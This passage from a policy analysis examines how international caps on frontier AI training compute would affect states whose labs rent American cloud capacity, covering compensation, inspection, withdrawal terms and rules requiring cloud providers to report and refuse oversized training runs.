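with a cluster: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6

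without a cluster: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15

France has four times as much to offer if the lab owns a cluster. If the chance that Washington would act alone is 50%, the figures are 1 with a cluster and 0.75 without one, so owning one matters much less. Washington therefore benefits from appearing willing to act alone, which gives France a reason to make doing so look harmful to American interests.

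### What a dependent state can ask for

A government whose labs rely on American computers also has a weaker claim to compensation. Without a cluster of its own, the invented lab would do 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP less on rented machines than it had planned. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% utilisation, and renting one costs an assumed $2 an hour, the missing work would have cost:

1.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 104 million chip-hours

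104 million × $2 ≈ $208 million

The lab doesn't have to pay the $208 million in rent, but it loses whatever profit the larger model would have earned, which nobody can measure. The American provider loses that rent unless it finds another customer, so its claim may be easier to prove. A lab that has borrowed money to buy chips must keep repaying the loan, although it could still use the chips for smaller runs and for serving.

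Compensation also gives labs and governments a reason to exaggerate their plans. A lab could announce a huge training run that it never expected to carry out, and its government could ask for payment to cancel it. Signed contracts, installed chips and secured loans are better evidence of a real plan than a target for 2030.

A state with its own computing capacity can ask for more in return for accepting a cap. Mistral's new chips could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so under a cap of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, France would give up 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that no American cloud company could have taken away before the negotiations. Few governments would build a cluster just to bargain with it, but a government already considering one would have another reason to go ahead.

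This could make an agreement harder to verify. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips beforehand so that they keep some unmonitored computing capacity. A large commercial cluster such as Mistral's is easy to find and much less worrying than a secret one. But each new site adds to the inspectors' work, and Barnett thinks the widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be practically impossible to reverse.

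### What the signature still buys

Giving up computing is only part of what a state can offer. Even if France's signature prevented no training at all, Washington might want it for other reasons.

Legitimacy is the hardest to value. An allied government that has agreed to a cap is less likely to treat American enforcement as bullying or to subsidise a way around it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a pessimistic case in which members can't switch off one another's computers and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Approval from many governments then matters because it makes cheating more embarrassing. But one more signature seldom makes much difference, so a single dependent state couldn't demand a lot in return for signing.

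Inspection access is a more concrete concession, but the host state controls most of it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country with a suspected site on its territory must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's governing council. If the French lab trains in Sweden, Sweden must admit them. France can offer the lab's records and access to its staff. The draft lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and the researcher's home state can supervise.

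France's power to enforce the cap is worth more because it applies wherever the lab goes. If an American provider turns the lab away, Washington can't easily stop it from training on a Chinese cloud, but France can forbid the lab's managers to do so and prosecute them if they disobey. Most governments would need new laws to do this. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they studied were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in their study legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. A state that already has the necessary laws can offer enforcement now, while others can offer only to legislate.

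The promise not to build a cluster may be the most valuable part, especially in a long agreement. The zero in the table describes a lab that has no cluster today, but Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary, and a rich country could build several clusters in that time. The promise is worth less if the United States and its allies would refuse to sell the country the chips, but it would still rule out a cluster of Chinese chips.

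Some dependent states have a bargaining advantage that doesn't come from their labs. Belfield notes that the companies behind the most advanced chips are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A Japanese or Korean lab may rely on American computers, but any agreement that controls the supply of chips needs its government's cooperation. The Emirates don't have this advantage. They have money, but they would have to convince the other parties that they would spend it on a cluster if the talks failed.

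The replies therefore show that a dependent state's consent has value even when its labs have little computing to give up. This doesn't fully restore the state's bargaining position, because Washington can start enforcing a cap without France, though it needs French cooperation to make the cap last.

### How proposed agreements treat rented computers

Scher and colleagues' draft sets much lower limits than the cap in the invented example. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. By the earlier estimates, these limits would have made both South Korea's A.X K1 (about 2 × 10²⁴) and Mistral Large 4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) illegal. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They describe their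 numbers as guesses and chose low ones because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

A lower cap makes it more important that states with their own clusters sign. With the limit at 10²⁴, Washington would still cut 1 × 10²⁶ from the hypothetical lab's plan by capping foreign customers, but France would now cut almost as much, 0.99 × 10²⁶, by signing. Caps would also have to fall over time, because a fixed limit would allow ever more capable models as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

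The draft mentions cloud customers in its commentary on chip sales, but not in its article on training. Countries that stay out of the agreement could not normally buy AI chips from members. Their labs could still rent chips located in member states, where monitors would make sure the labs obeyed the limits. Members could also ban such rentals. A lab that depends on rented computers would therefore face the cap whether or not its government had signed, as the invented lab does when Washington caps foreign customers.

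The draft is less clear about American-run data centres in countries outside the agreement. Members must declare all but the smallest clusters "within their jurisdiction", but the draft's list of definitions doesn't include that term. If jurisdiction depends on the operator's nationality, Washington would have to declare Oracle's machines in Abu Dhabi even if the Emirates had refused to join. If it depends on territory alone, nobody would have to declare them, and Washington would give up its claim over American operators abroad. The ban on selling chips to non-members would keep the site from growing but would not stop a training run on the chips already there.

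Scher and colleagues come closest to solving the problem in their agreement's article on research, which bars members from funding, hosting or supplying chips for prohibited research. In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires someone in another to operate chips in a third, and each state is responsible for its part. The article on training doesn't list these forms of support. Adding such a list would make it clear that renting out chips for an illegal training run is itself a breach, wherever the customer is based.

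Dependent states would have little say in running this agreement. The United States and China would form its governing council and could later admit others, and only the council could approve amendments. A permitted run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and either could refuse or demand changes. A French lab that now relies on an American company's service would need approval from both governments' inspectors for such a run, even on its own machines in France. The researchers suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return. They also propose sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against states that pursue superintelligence.

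Belfield proposes a different bargain, modelled on nuclear treaties. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check that governments enforce them. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the standards. Because chips go out of date quickly, a state could not simply stockpile them and leave the agreement. The plan would start from risk assessments and government approval for very large training runs, so a lab that met the standards might give up some time and secrecy but still train its model.

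In this plan, a dependent state gives up the freedom to set weaker rules in exchange for a supply of chips. Belfield calls a country that refuses a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Belfield also admits that the plan, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, can be criticized for dividing countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not, and expects large importers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the plan.

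China's role differs greatly between the two plans. Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China in charge together, so Chinese clouds would have to obey the same limits as American ones. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. In that case, a lab that an American provider turned away could try a Chinese one, so a promise by the lab's home state to forbid this would matter a great deal.

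### Leaving an agreement

A state's right to leave the agreement is worth no more than the training capacity it would regain. If France withdrew while Washington kept the cap on foreign customers, the hypothetical lab could return to training at 1 × 10²⁶ if it had its own cluster, but would otherwise gain nothing. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large clusters, so under their terms the lab would gain nothing either way.

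Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained the chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members would have time to respond. But a lab that rents a finished cluster doesn't have to build one, so four months might be too long if members' cloud companies could still serve outsiders without limit.

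In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO sign the treaty, but some less capable states may not. Japan, South Korea and the Emirates could be among those left out. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of getting ahead of the signatories could count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which international law sometimes accepts as a reason to end a treaty. If a Japanese lab used American machines to overtake the signatories' labs, China could therefore leave because of a model that an American company had made possible. A treaty that restrained American labs but not American clouds would have this weakness.

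### Rules for cloud providers

An agreement could require cloud companies to identify large customers and report every large training run, to catch labs that split a run between providers. The hypothetical lab would need only four providers to reach its full 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Belfield suggests that governments share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud jobs, but this would not catch the lab, because someone would need to match customer names across the four providers.

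A shared register could do the matching. The lab would register each run before starting it and receive a number and a computing allowance, from which each provider would deduct the computing it supplied. The lab would also have to report its use of its own cluster. A dishonest lab could still register the second half of a run as a new model. Scher and colleagues would make this harder by requiring labs to submit their training code and data before every run above 10²² FLOP, but this would reveal trade secrets to foreign officials.

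A register also leaves out clusters too small to report. Barnett worries that labs may learn to spread one training run over many such clusters. Possible responses include limiting the clusters' memory, lowering the reporting threshold and asking internet companies to look for suspicious traffic, but each would mean monitoring more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

The same reporting rule would also matter in a deal between only Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical early stage in which the two governments notify each other of major training runs and exchange the locations and capacities of data centres. The governments would have to decide whether Washington must report a French lab's training run on an American cloud. If Washington reported only American labs' runs, China would know how large the data centres were but not who was using them.

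Reporting does little unless providers also refuse runs above the cap. Under a shared refusal rule, every provider based in a member state would refuse such runs, regardless of the customer's nationality or the machines' location. If only American companies did this, their customers could move to OVHcloud or Alibaba. If China stayed out, customers could still use Chinese clouds, though this would be a small loophole as long as those clouds lack chips abroad. A lab could also move to a domestic cloud, so each member would have to apply the rule to companies that serve only its own market and to labs with their own machines.

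The greater danger for dependent states is that Washington would use the system for other purposes. Once American providers had to identify foreign labs and be ready to disconnect them, the government could use the same lists and procedures in a trade dispute. The agreement could require a joint decision before refusing any run below the cap. The president could still use emergency powers to refuse one, but that would breach a treaty instead of being an ordinary use of American law. Joint decisions would need to be quick enough to affect a run in progress. Scher and colleagues give a member accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.

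Belfield describes a technical version of shared control, in which chips would start a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. If France held one of the keys, neither Washington nor France could authorise a run alone. This would give more parties the power to stop training without protecting a lab's ability to train. The technology also needs years of development.

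The United States and other members could promise not to cut off a complying state's labs for runs below the cap. The invented lab would then keep access to at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on rented machines. This is probably the most useful thing Washington can offer a dependent state, and Washington would give up little if it has no wish to cut off allies. The promise could also reduce the incentive to build domestic clusters, which would leave fewer sites to inspect.

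After the order of June 2026, allied governments may doubt that such a promise would survive an emergency. Members could make it more credible by placing some chips in the dependent state and training and licensing a local company to run them if the provider withdrew. They could also agree that a wrongful refusal would free the lab's home state from its own promise not to build. Each time Washington broke its promise, it would then lose part of the restraint it had negotiated.
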